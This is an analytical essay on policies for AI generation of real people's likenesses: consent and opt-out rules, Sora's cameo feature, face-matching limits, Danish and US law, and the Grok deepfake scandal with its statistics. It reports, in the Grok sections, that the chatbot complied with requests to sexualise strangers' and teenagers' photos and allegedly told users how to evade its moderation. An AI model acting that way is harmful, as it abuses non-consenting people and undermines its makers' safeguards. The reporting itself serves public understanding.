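When OpenAI said that Martin Luther King Jr.'s family should control how others use his likeness, it made permission matter more than what the videos showed. Supporters of a consent-based approach would require permission to depict anyone. They believe that using a person's likeness (the features that make someone recognisable) without permission is itself wrong, whether or not the person is famous or the picture is offensive.

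Someone took a photo from the profile of Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, and turned it into a video in which she appeared to speak. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe allowed that such a clip might carry a satire label, but she still found it deeply intrusive to see her own body and face turned into something that wasn't her. A nudity or violence filter would probably not have flagged a video of a clothed woman talking.

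A consent rule could also handle the picture of the woman in the bar. Her former partner would need her permission, which he doesn't have, while she could make the same picture for a party invitation. A content rule would probably allow both requests, and a ban on editing photos of people would block both. But a consent rule depends on how well the provider records who has agreed to what.

### Opting out and opting in

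An opt-out rule lets a generator depict people until they object, while an opt-in rule requires their agreement first. The choice matters most for people who never state a preference. If only one person in a hundred ever contacts an AI company about their face, an opt-out rule lets any user generate images of the other 99, and an opt-in rule protects them.

OpenAI chose an opt-out for adult public figures in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang wrote that the company wanted its policies to apply equally regardless of status. Its staff didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so they created an opt-out list for anyone the model could depict. Under this approach, the model first learns a person's face from its training data. If the person finds out and objects, the system then has to recognise and refuse requests to depict them. Pictures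 that users made before the objection stay in circulation.

One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures. An opt-out list of faces that the model can generate without a reference photo gives little protection to most private people, who are at risk from uploaded photos.

### How Sora 2 recorded consent

OpenAI took the opt-in approach in September 2025 with the "cameo" feature of its video app Sora. Users who wanted to appear in videos first scanned their faces. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that they had to follow a series of instructions to authenticate themselves. This makes it harder to enrol someone else using a stolen photo. Sora could then generate realistic videos of the user, who could also make the likeness public for others to use, according to iAfrica.

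OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not enrolled. Classifiers still checked videos of people who had enrolled for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. Teenagers had stricter default limits on how others could use their likeness. If a classifier detected a possible minor in a cameo, OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to every video based on that cameo.

Sora's consent feature was therefore an exception to a blanket restriction, with additional content rules. The restriction made the feature much easier to run. Because the app rejected all other photos of people, OpenAI didn't need to know who was in them. It only had to keep track of the people who had consented.

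In OpenAI's tests, the safety system missed 1.6% of unsafe sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, compared with about 4% of those that didn't. It also wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless videos that used a likeness, compared with 3.8% of those that didn't. But these results are for the nudity filters. OpenAI did not publish how often Sora depicted people who had not consented, which is the figure needed to judge whether the opt-in worked.

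### Disputes over the dead, the famous and the willing

Ubergizmo (2026) wrote that deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures quickly filled Sora despite its stated restrictions, and that families of the people depicted were among those who objected. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* described racist videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

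Any consent rule is hard to apply to the dead, who can neither agree nor object. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate complained, so in practice his family had to opt out. Opting out may suit a well-known estate with lawyers, but it does less for a historical figure who has no living relatives or whose descendants disagree. Heirs can also only guess at what the dead person would have wanted.

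AP (2026) noted that Hollywood was alarmed too. According to Creative Bloq, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, complained of copyright infringement, and OpenAI switched to an opt-in policy for protected characters. The owners of those characters could then expect the company to ask first, as it already did for living people.

Some of the trouble involved people who had agreed to appear. Creative Bloq reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to be surprised that people "don't want their cameo to say offensive things". Someone who lets friends put them in a cooking video has not agreed to be shown delivering a racist speech. Permission therefore needs terms, such as "comedy is fine, but nothing political". The person depicted can set those terms, but the provider's software has to judge whether each video meets them, which brings all the difficulties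 of a context-sensitive rule.

OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after the company Cameo won a court challenge over the name. In March 2026, OpenAI decided to accept users' attestations for photos of other people instead of a recording by the person depicted, which was a considerable retreat from the original idea.

On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, and the feature with it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the API would close on September 24, five months after the app, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) added that OpenAI would not support video generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. Downloads had peaked at about 3.3 million in November. The computing shortage and falling interest are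 enough to explain the closure, so it is weak evidence that consent features can't work.

### Recognising someone who has said no

A provider that promises not to depict someone has to detect when a user asks for that person. The simplest method is to compare the prompt with a list of names. Misspellings can defeat this filter, as they did in Microsoft's Designer, and common names can make it block the wrong person. If a senator called John Smith opts out, the filter may also refuse a picture of a plumber called John Smith.

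Users can also describe a person without a name, for example as "the current president of France", and a language model can often identify the person. It will have more trouble with a list of physical features that happens to produce a famous face. For a prompt such as "put this man in a prison uniform", the system has to analyze the photo to identify him.

For photos, the provider needs face matching. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. The provider stores a template for each protected person. When a user uploads a photo or the generator finishes a picture, the system computes a new template and compares it with the stored ones. If the new template is close enough to a stored one, the system treats the two faces as the same person.

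This is manageable for one enrolled user or a few thousand celebrities, but false matches become more likely as the list grows. Let *f* be the chance that two different people's faces wrongly match, and *N* the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unlisted person's face matches someone on the list is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The table assumes an invented *f* of one in a million.

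| People on the list | Chance that an unlisted face wrongly matches someone |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% |

A provider could require a closer match, but then it would miss more pictures of people who are on the list. Invented faces raise the same problem, because an imaginary man reading a newspaper will resemble some real person. A face-matching system that protected everyone would refuse so many pictures of people that it would work much like a blanket restriction.

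Letting the person depicted decide would also require a biometric register, a database of templates of people's faces. To protect people who had never heard of the product, a provider would have to collect their faces without asking, which conflicts with the aim of respecting consent. If the register included only volunteers, the people most anxious to keep their faces away from AI companies would have to give them a scan to be protected. A public body could hold the register instead, but a leak or a police request would then affect the whole population.

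An opt-in rule avoids the register by assuming that anyone who hasn't enrolled has refused. But users then can't edit photos of those people, including a grandmother who doesn't own a smartphone.

### Denmark and the United States write consent into law

Legislators have started to give people rights over their likenesses that don't depend on a provider's settings. In June 2025, Denmark's government and six other parties agreed to back a Ministry of Culture proposal to amend the Copyright Act. The amendment would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as face and voice, and would protect artists against imitations of their performances.

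The law's start date has slipped repeatedly. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave an expected date of March 31, 2026, and the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) gave July 1. Stampe introduced the bill in parliament only on October 8 and hoped it would take effect at the new year.

The Danish proposal restricts sharing, so a user could still generate a picture of a colleague but would need their consent to publish it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the draft would give people a legal basis for having platforms remove imitations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how platforms handle illegal content. Protection would last for 50 years after death. King died in 1968, so his protection would have ended in 2018, and his estate would have had no claim under this rule against the Sora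 videos.

Some lawyers agree with the aim but not with the use of copyright. In *Spørgsmål 26*, a question put to the minister in the Danish parliament, a member cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who called the idea right but the legal framework wrong. The member saw a paradox in using copyright, which traditionally helps people share and sell creative work through licences, in a bill that is supposed to stop sharing. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) also examine the choice critically in *Copyright or personality rights?*. European law has traditionally treated voice and image as personality rights, which, according to Verfassungsblog, their holder can't transfer. This matters to anyone who wants the person depicted to decide, because if people can sign away rights in their faces, a young actor who needs work may sell them to a studio, which would then decide who can depict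 the actor.

The American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would make likeness a form of property for everyone. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes it as creating a federal intellectual property right to control the use of one's likeness in digital replicas. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing an unauthorised replica as well as for distributing one, so the bill, unlike Denmark's, covers the making of the picture. Online platforms would also have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

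The May 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act is the bill's fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. On September 30, its sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

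The European Parliament has applied a consent requirement to the generators themselves, but only for sexual material. Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026) reported in June that the Parliament had approved a ban on AI systems that create CSAM, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A provider can comply by refusing to make sexual images of anyone recognisable, which doesn't require a register of faces.

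### People who can't use the system

An opt-out puts the work on the person who stands to be harmed. That person has to learn that a generator can depict them, find the form, prove who they are, and repeat the process with every other company. A film star has an agent to do this, but a schoolteacher may learn about the generator only when pupils pass around a picture it made of the teacher.

Supporters could reply that a shared list, like the registers that let people refuse marketing calls, would let people object once for all developers. That would reduce the paperwork, but the list would still have to include people's faces to protect them from uploads, and developers could ignore it. Opt-in is better for private people, provided that the company also refuses photos of everyone who hasn't enrolled, but this would keep most of the blanket restriction that supporters hoped to replace.

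A consent rule is harder to apply to children, who can't give legally valid consent. A parent could consent for them, and many would for a birthday card. But a provider can't easily tell a parent from a stranger who claims to be one, and a class photo might need permission from 25 families. Some parents also share pictures that their children later wish they hadn't. A strict supporter of consent would conclude that nobody should edit a child's photo until the child is old enough to agree, which amounts to OpenAI's blanket rule of 2025. Nobody's permission, including a parent's, could make a sexual image of a child acceptable, so consent can narrow what a provider allows for children but can't replace rules about content.

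### A politician's veto

Consent rules are least attractive when the person depicted holds power. A senator who dislikes being mocked could join an opt-out list before an election, and the generator would then block satirical pictures of the senator as well as fraudulent ones. Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate, but described no exception to the list for satire. Exempting elected officials would again require deciding who is important enough to be treated differently, which she wanted to avoid.

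Politicians do have grounds for complaint. Stampe said that people had misused the likeness of Karsten Hønge, a member of the Danish parliament, in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Such posts can deceive voters about what a politician stands for, and that deception is hard to defend as criticism.

Denmark's draft allows imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill. Justitia, a Danish organisation that commented on the draft, worried that its limit on misinformation could leave satirists unsure what they may publish. According to Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, Justitia was particularly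 concerned that Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation.

Other countries have adopted or proposed different rules. France punishes people for spreading AI-made images of someone without consent only if the image is not obviously artificial and has no label saying it is. This rule is easier for satirists to follow, but it would not satisfy someone who feels as Stampe did about a video that might have carried a label. A proposal in Lithuania's parliament would require consent for any realistic imitation. Martinkutė reported in *Seime siūloma drausti balso, atvaizdo imitacijas be sutikimo, išimčių nedarant net parodijoms* that it makes no exception even for parody. It would be the simplest of these rules to apply, but it would give politicians the veto that critics fear.

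Cruz raised the same concern about the NO FAKES Act. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he asked whether the AI images that President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion, could break the law. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". American constitutional law protects much satire of public figures, so courts would probably have to decide how far the new right extends.

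Stampe also wants judges to decide when a claim of satire is only an excuse, and she admits this will be difficult. A court can hear both sides and consider how the picture spread, but an image generator has to accept or refuse a request within seconds, before anyone has published anything. Leaving the question of satire to the courts would mean making the picture first.

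## The case for punishing misuse instead of blocking, and the Grok episode

People who favor punishing misuse over blocking images would let generators draw almost anything and have the police, courts and platforms deal with users who hurt someone with the result. Courts already treat jokes this way, usually deciding whether one is defamatory after somebody has published it.

The argument starts from the many lawful uses of a general-purpose tool. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable when people infringed copyright with its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. The ruling does not resolve legal questions about deepfakes, but its reasoning applies fairly well to image generators. A swimwear shop, a costume designer and a woman choosing a bikini may want the same edit as a stalker.

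Defenders of bans think the provider should refuse to make the picture of the woman in the bar because it can't check whether she consented. Supporters of punishment think that, for the same reason, the provider shouldn't be the one to decide. The user usually knows whether she agreed and where the picture will go next, which is a good reason to hold the user responsible.

American judges also tend to be more suspicious of orders that stop people from speaking than of penalties afterwards. This free speech principle restrains governments, so a company may refuse whatever it likes. But when a few companies run the most popular generators, their refusals affect millions of people, and a refused user gets no hearing. Unlike a ban, penalties also spare people who did nothing wrong, such as the parent with the birthday photo.

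X, Elon Musk's social network, took this position during the scandal over Grok, a chatbot with a public account there. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's Safety account posted the warning at the start of January 2026.

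The comparison with uploading leaves out the company's role. When someone prompted Grok under a post on X, the company's model made the picture and the company's own account published it, whereas a website that receives an uploaded picture had no part in making it. The warning also covered only illegal content. In many places it was unclear whether the law prohibited editing a picture of a clothed adult to show them in a bikini, so the threatened consequences might not have applied.

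### Grok's image editor from December 2025

Users had been getting Grok to undress women in photos since at least May 2025, and in August its maker, xAI, added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. On December 29, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. Two days later he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

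*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many.

A user could reply to a stranger's photo on X with "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would publicly post the edited image under the original, where the woman and her followers could see it. The user didn't need to find an undressing app or even save the photo. Some of the women were musicians and actresses, and others appeared to be ordinary X users.

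*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3, Grok's account had posted that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them, though a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers were doing. The first visible change came on January 9, when X let only paying users request images from Grok's account. Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress anyone they liked, and that everyone else could still use the edit button on X or Grok's own app and website. Even so, Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly.

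A paywall fits the idea of punishing misuse, since a payment makes a user easier to identify later. But on January 14, X began blocking edits based on what they showed. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok's X account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate new images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where those images were illegal. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post from the same day in which Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. X adopted these context-sensitive rules about two weeks after warning users that it would punish misuse.

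The new rule partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover the app or the website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On March 19, xAI restricted the image tool on both to subscribers.

Reports of abuse continued after that. In June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned new restrictions on Grok and repeated Reuters' finding that it made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon alleged in November that Grok could still produce such images and that it told users how to get around its moderation, according to The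 Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia's investigators had got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

### What the three main counts measured

The widely quoted figures for the episode come from separate analyses that used different dates and definitions. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users and used a Google model to describe each one. The Times used one model to detect women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether each image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used an OpenAI model to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million.

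| Analysis | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| The Times (Conger and colleagues) | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to about January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

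The Times applied its 41% figure to all 4.4 million images to reach an estimate of 1.8 million. The Center judged 12,995 images in its sample to be sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder reports the resulting estimates for all of X as 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

Part of the difference arises because the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%. If the Center's images had the same mix, its figure for women would be about 53%. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with definitions. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center included photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing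 clothing, or in sexual poses or situations. An ordinary beach photo of someone in swimwear would therefore count as sexualised. The Times called its estimate conservative.

Other estimates vary even more. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of Grok's output in early January and calculated that 85% of its images were sexualised. In December, the detection company Copyleaks had estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. The Center's total works out at 190 a minute, but Copyleaks made its estimate before most of the surge and limited it to nonconsensual images.

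None of the three main counts measured consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised by the Center's definition, and so would a model's edit of her own photo. The Center also ignored the prompts, so it could not separate edits of real photos from pictures of people who don't exist. The Independent, in an article carried by Newswav, added that nobody could tell whether the original photos had already been sexualised.

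Indirect evidence suggests that many of the people pictured had not agreed. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for images. About 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the user was replying to someone else's post. Those percentages cover every kind of mention, including factual questions, so they don't measure how many images were nonconsensual. Bouchaud's examples are stronger evidence. Teenagers, mostly girls, posted photos of themselves with requests such as "depict me as a ballerina", and other users then asked Grok for degrading or sexual versions of the same photos. Grok complied in all of these instances.

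Musk's companies have reason to distrust the Center, which Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. But the Times reached a figure in the millions with its own method, so the Center's estimate is not the only evidence of the episode's scale.

### How certain is the figure for children?

The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images, so chance matters much more for it than for the estimate of 3 million. The share in the sample is 101 ÷ 20,000, or 0.505%. For a random sample, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* images is

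√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.05%.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.41% to 0.60%. The Center's published totals imply that Grok posted about 4.62 million images, so the interval corresponds to roughly 18,800 to 27,900 images of children.

That calculation assumes all 101 labels are correct. If software alone had done the labelling, even a tiny false-positive rate would matter, because it would apply to nearly 20,000 other images. The next table shows how many of the 101 would be mistakes at different false-positive rates, assuming the software missed no sexualised images of children.

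| Share of other images wrongly flagged | Mistakes among the 101 | Corrected estimate for X |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23,300 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18,700 |
| 0.25% | 50 | 11,800 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 230 |

An error rate of one in 200 would account for almost all of the finding. But Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center's researchers checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This check should have removed most false positives, although people also misjudge age. It would not have found images of children that the software had missed. If the software missed a tenth of them, the best estimate would rise to about 25,900. Apart from chance, the Center's figure is therefore at least as likely to be too low as too high.

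Red Hot Cyber also reports an F1 score of 95% for the software. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both could be 95%, or one could be perfect and the other about 90.5%. If the score applies to the "sexualised" label, the true total is the flagged total multiplied by precision and divided by recall, which gives between 2.7 and 3.3 million. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total more than this margin of error does.

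Bouchaud found far fewer images of minors than the Center did. About 2% of Bouchaud's sample showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the total. The difference from the Center's 0.5% is too large to be due to chance, but the samples covered different days, and Bouchaud's was not described as random.

The Center's estimate of 23,000 images is the middle of a range, and it includes pictures of children in swimwear, some of which might not meet a legal definition of CSAM. People have since quoted the estimate as if it were firmer. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images.

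The counts also leave out whatever users made in Grok's app and on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that users of a dark web forum were sharing criminal images, including topless pictures of girls, that they said came from Grok. A week later, Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. The forum users may have been wrong about the source, but a count of public posts on X would not have included the images either way.

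### Punishing users after the fact

By July 2026, xAI could cite some results from punishing users. It said in a court filing that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported these figures.

That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio probably understates the risk to an offender, since several reports may concern the same person, police may take months to act, and xAI may not hear about every arrest. It still suggests that users who expect to avoid arrest will often be right. The figures also concern suspected CSAM, which police take most seriously, so a man who makes an image of a colleague in a bikini faces a much lower risk.

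The filing was part of xAI's lawsuit against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The lawsuit was one of the first in which an AI company sued its own user over explicit material. xAI alleged that he had uploaded ordinary photos of adults and minors and tried to turn them into sexual deepfakes. It said he had set out to use Grok for crime and had exposed the company to legal and reputational harm. xAI asked for damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

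A supporter of punishing misuse could welcome the suit, since it seeks to hold the user liable. But it also presents xAI as a victim, and Techdirt, a technology site that has long defended free speech online, criticized it for that. Its article *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recalled that Musk had joined in the undressing trend and promoted it, and mocked xAI for acting as if it had no part in the problem. One can believe that users are responsible for what they make and still think that a company shares the blame when its owner advertises the misuse.

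Punishing misuse also puts a heavy burden on the person depicted. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November over images that Grok posted under a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes her allegations, which remain unproven. She says that some images showed her without her hijab and others showed insults written on her forehead. When she reported them around January 2, she says, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She went to the police the next day, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private.

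If her account is accurate, she had to change her behaviour even though she had done nothing wrong. The Center's findings also suggest that removal was slow, even for the worst images. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X on January 15, and that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

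### Regulators and courts turn to the company

Most of the legal action since January has targeted Musk's companies rather than their users. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok that month and restored access by February 1. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company promised or introduced further safeguards.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duty to protect people from illegal content, and was also examining how X handles complaints. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.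 Her article came out the same week the EU's ban on undressing tools took effect.

French police searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that had grown to include sexual deepfakes, and Musk did not attend an April hearing in Paris. The British and Irish data protection authorities also opened investigations. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

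Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed the first private lawsuit on January 15. She said that users had made sexual images from her photos, including one of her as a child. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato in June. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

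On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. These cases bear most directly on who should be responsible. Both states argue under consumer protection law that the companies assured people that Grok had strong safeguards when it did not. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, describes the case as brought on behalf of millions of Virginians with X accounts who believed those assurances. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon up to $25,000.

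A company could avoid the claim about false assurances by promising less. Oregon's additional claim, that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, is harder to avoid. If a court agrees, a provider in Oregon could not defend itself simply by blaming the user who typed the prompt. Virginia's complaint alleges that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" meant to win users for a lagging product.

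X's safety team replied that the platform prohibits sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent, and that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards. That may be true of some users, but it poorly describes those in January who typed a few plain words under a photo and got what they asked for. The two state cases are unresolved.

### Would a ban on depicting people have prevented it?

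Laws against CSAM were in force when the surge began, and X warned users within the first few days. Grok's account still kept posting images at a high rate until X limited who could request them. A supporter of punishment can fairly answer that deterrence takes time, because people have to see offenders arrested before they fear arrest. But deterrence that takes months is too slow for a product that posted 4.4 million images in nine days.

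The surge is strong evidence that an easy photo editor with weak content checks, placed inside a large social network, will produce abuse on a huge scale. It is less clear which part mattered most, because the one-click button, Musk's promotion and Grok's public replies were all present at once, and no comparable network had the button without the publicity. An editor that returned its pictures privately might have attracted fewer people who wanted to humiliate someone publicly.

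A person appeared in 94% of the images in Bouchaud's sample from Grok's account, so a perfectly enforced ban on depicting people would have stopped almost all of them, including every image of people in minimal attire. It would also have blocked the 41% of images that showed people dressed in other ways. Some of those were cruel too, such as an edit that put a teenager in an SS uniform, which a nudity filter would have allowed.

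Bans covering only public figures or people who look 18 or younger would have missed most of the problem, since 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. A ban on editing photos of real people fits the reported abuse much better, but the counts don't include which images began as real photos, so we can't tell from them how much of the abuse it would have stopped.

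The inequality used earlier to weigh a ban gives a very different result for Grok than for Sora. If only one in ten of the images the Center called sexualised was abusive, and all other images were harmless, then *p*, the share of abusive images, is 6.5%. A ban then does more good than harm if one abusive image is more than about 14 times as bad as one harmless image is good. Almost anyone would accept a ban at that threshold, whereas the threshold for Sora's filtered uploads was about 62,500.

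But that compares a ban with the weak checks of early January, and xAI had other choices. The January 14 rule stopped most bikini edits by Grok's X account without refusing every picture of a person. Nobody knows how much other abuse, such as the SS uniform, a well-enforced version of that rule would have let through. xAI never applied the rule consistently across the app, the website and X, and it never tried a blanket ban on depicting people. Restricting Grok would not have cleared X of such pictures either, because the problem of sexual AI images made without consent extends far beyond Grok, as Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X*.

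## Whether blocking in one product prevents abuse or moves it elsewhere

Critics of blanket restrictions argue that abusers blocked by one product, such as Grok, switch to another, so a ban moves abuse without reducing it much. An abuser can run an open-weight model on a home computer or use an undressing app, a service built to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. A parent who wants to edit a birthday photo is unlikely to do either. On this view, a ban in ChatGPT or Gemini blocks legitimate uses for millions of people and protects few victims.

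Defenders of bans think more people make abusive images when it is easy to do so. A boy who would tap a button under a classmate's photo may not bother to find a separate app, pay for it and trust it with his card number. Grok's surge supports this view, because its output could hardly have risen fourteenfold within days if everyone who wanted such pictures had already been making them elsewhere. Output fell after X limited requests to paying users, but nobody counted how many non-paying users switched to another tool.

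The two sides are partly talking about different people. Critics have in mind the patient adult who collects CSAM, while defenders are thinking of the boy. How much a ban prevents therefore depends on how much of the abuse each commits and which tools they use. The existing statistics were not designed to measure that, and people often misread them.

### Images that analysts have confirmed

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts assess whether suspected child sexual abuse material breaks UK law. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. These came from 491 reports, since a single report can lead to many files.

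In October 2026, the foundation announced that it had confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). That is 40% more than the 4,512 images confirmed in all of 2025, a figure reported in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), and the monthly rate nearly tripled. The 2025 total of 8,029 is not comparable because it includes 3,443 videos.

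However, 2025 was a low year for still images. The foundation assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. Confirmed still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The monthly rate in early 2026 was a little under double the 2024 rate.

The foundation's analysts attribute the dip to the release of several open video models in 2025, when they saw people who made this material switch from stills to video. But the foundation doesn't record such shifts systematically, and it warns that its video total depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. The counts are good evidence that the material exists in quantity and is increasingly realistic, but they don't measure how much of it people are making.

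According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, analysts confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of all kinds that year, and about one in 635 of them included AI-generated imagery. That share probably understates the problem, because analysts can't see what people keep on their own devices or send through encrypted networks.

British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service the foundation runs with the helpline Childline. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 420 reports of suspected faked images in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these figures include images that may have been altered with ordinary editing software. They also depend on children knowing about the service. But the number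 of children targeted is what matters, and these figures come closer to it than a count of files does.

### Reports that mention AI

The American figures are far larger because they count reports of suspected child exploitation that have some link to generative AI. Companies and the public send these reports to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It breaks down the 2025 figure as follows.

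| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
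| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
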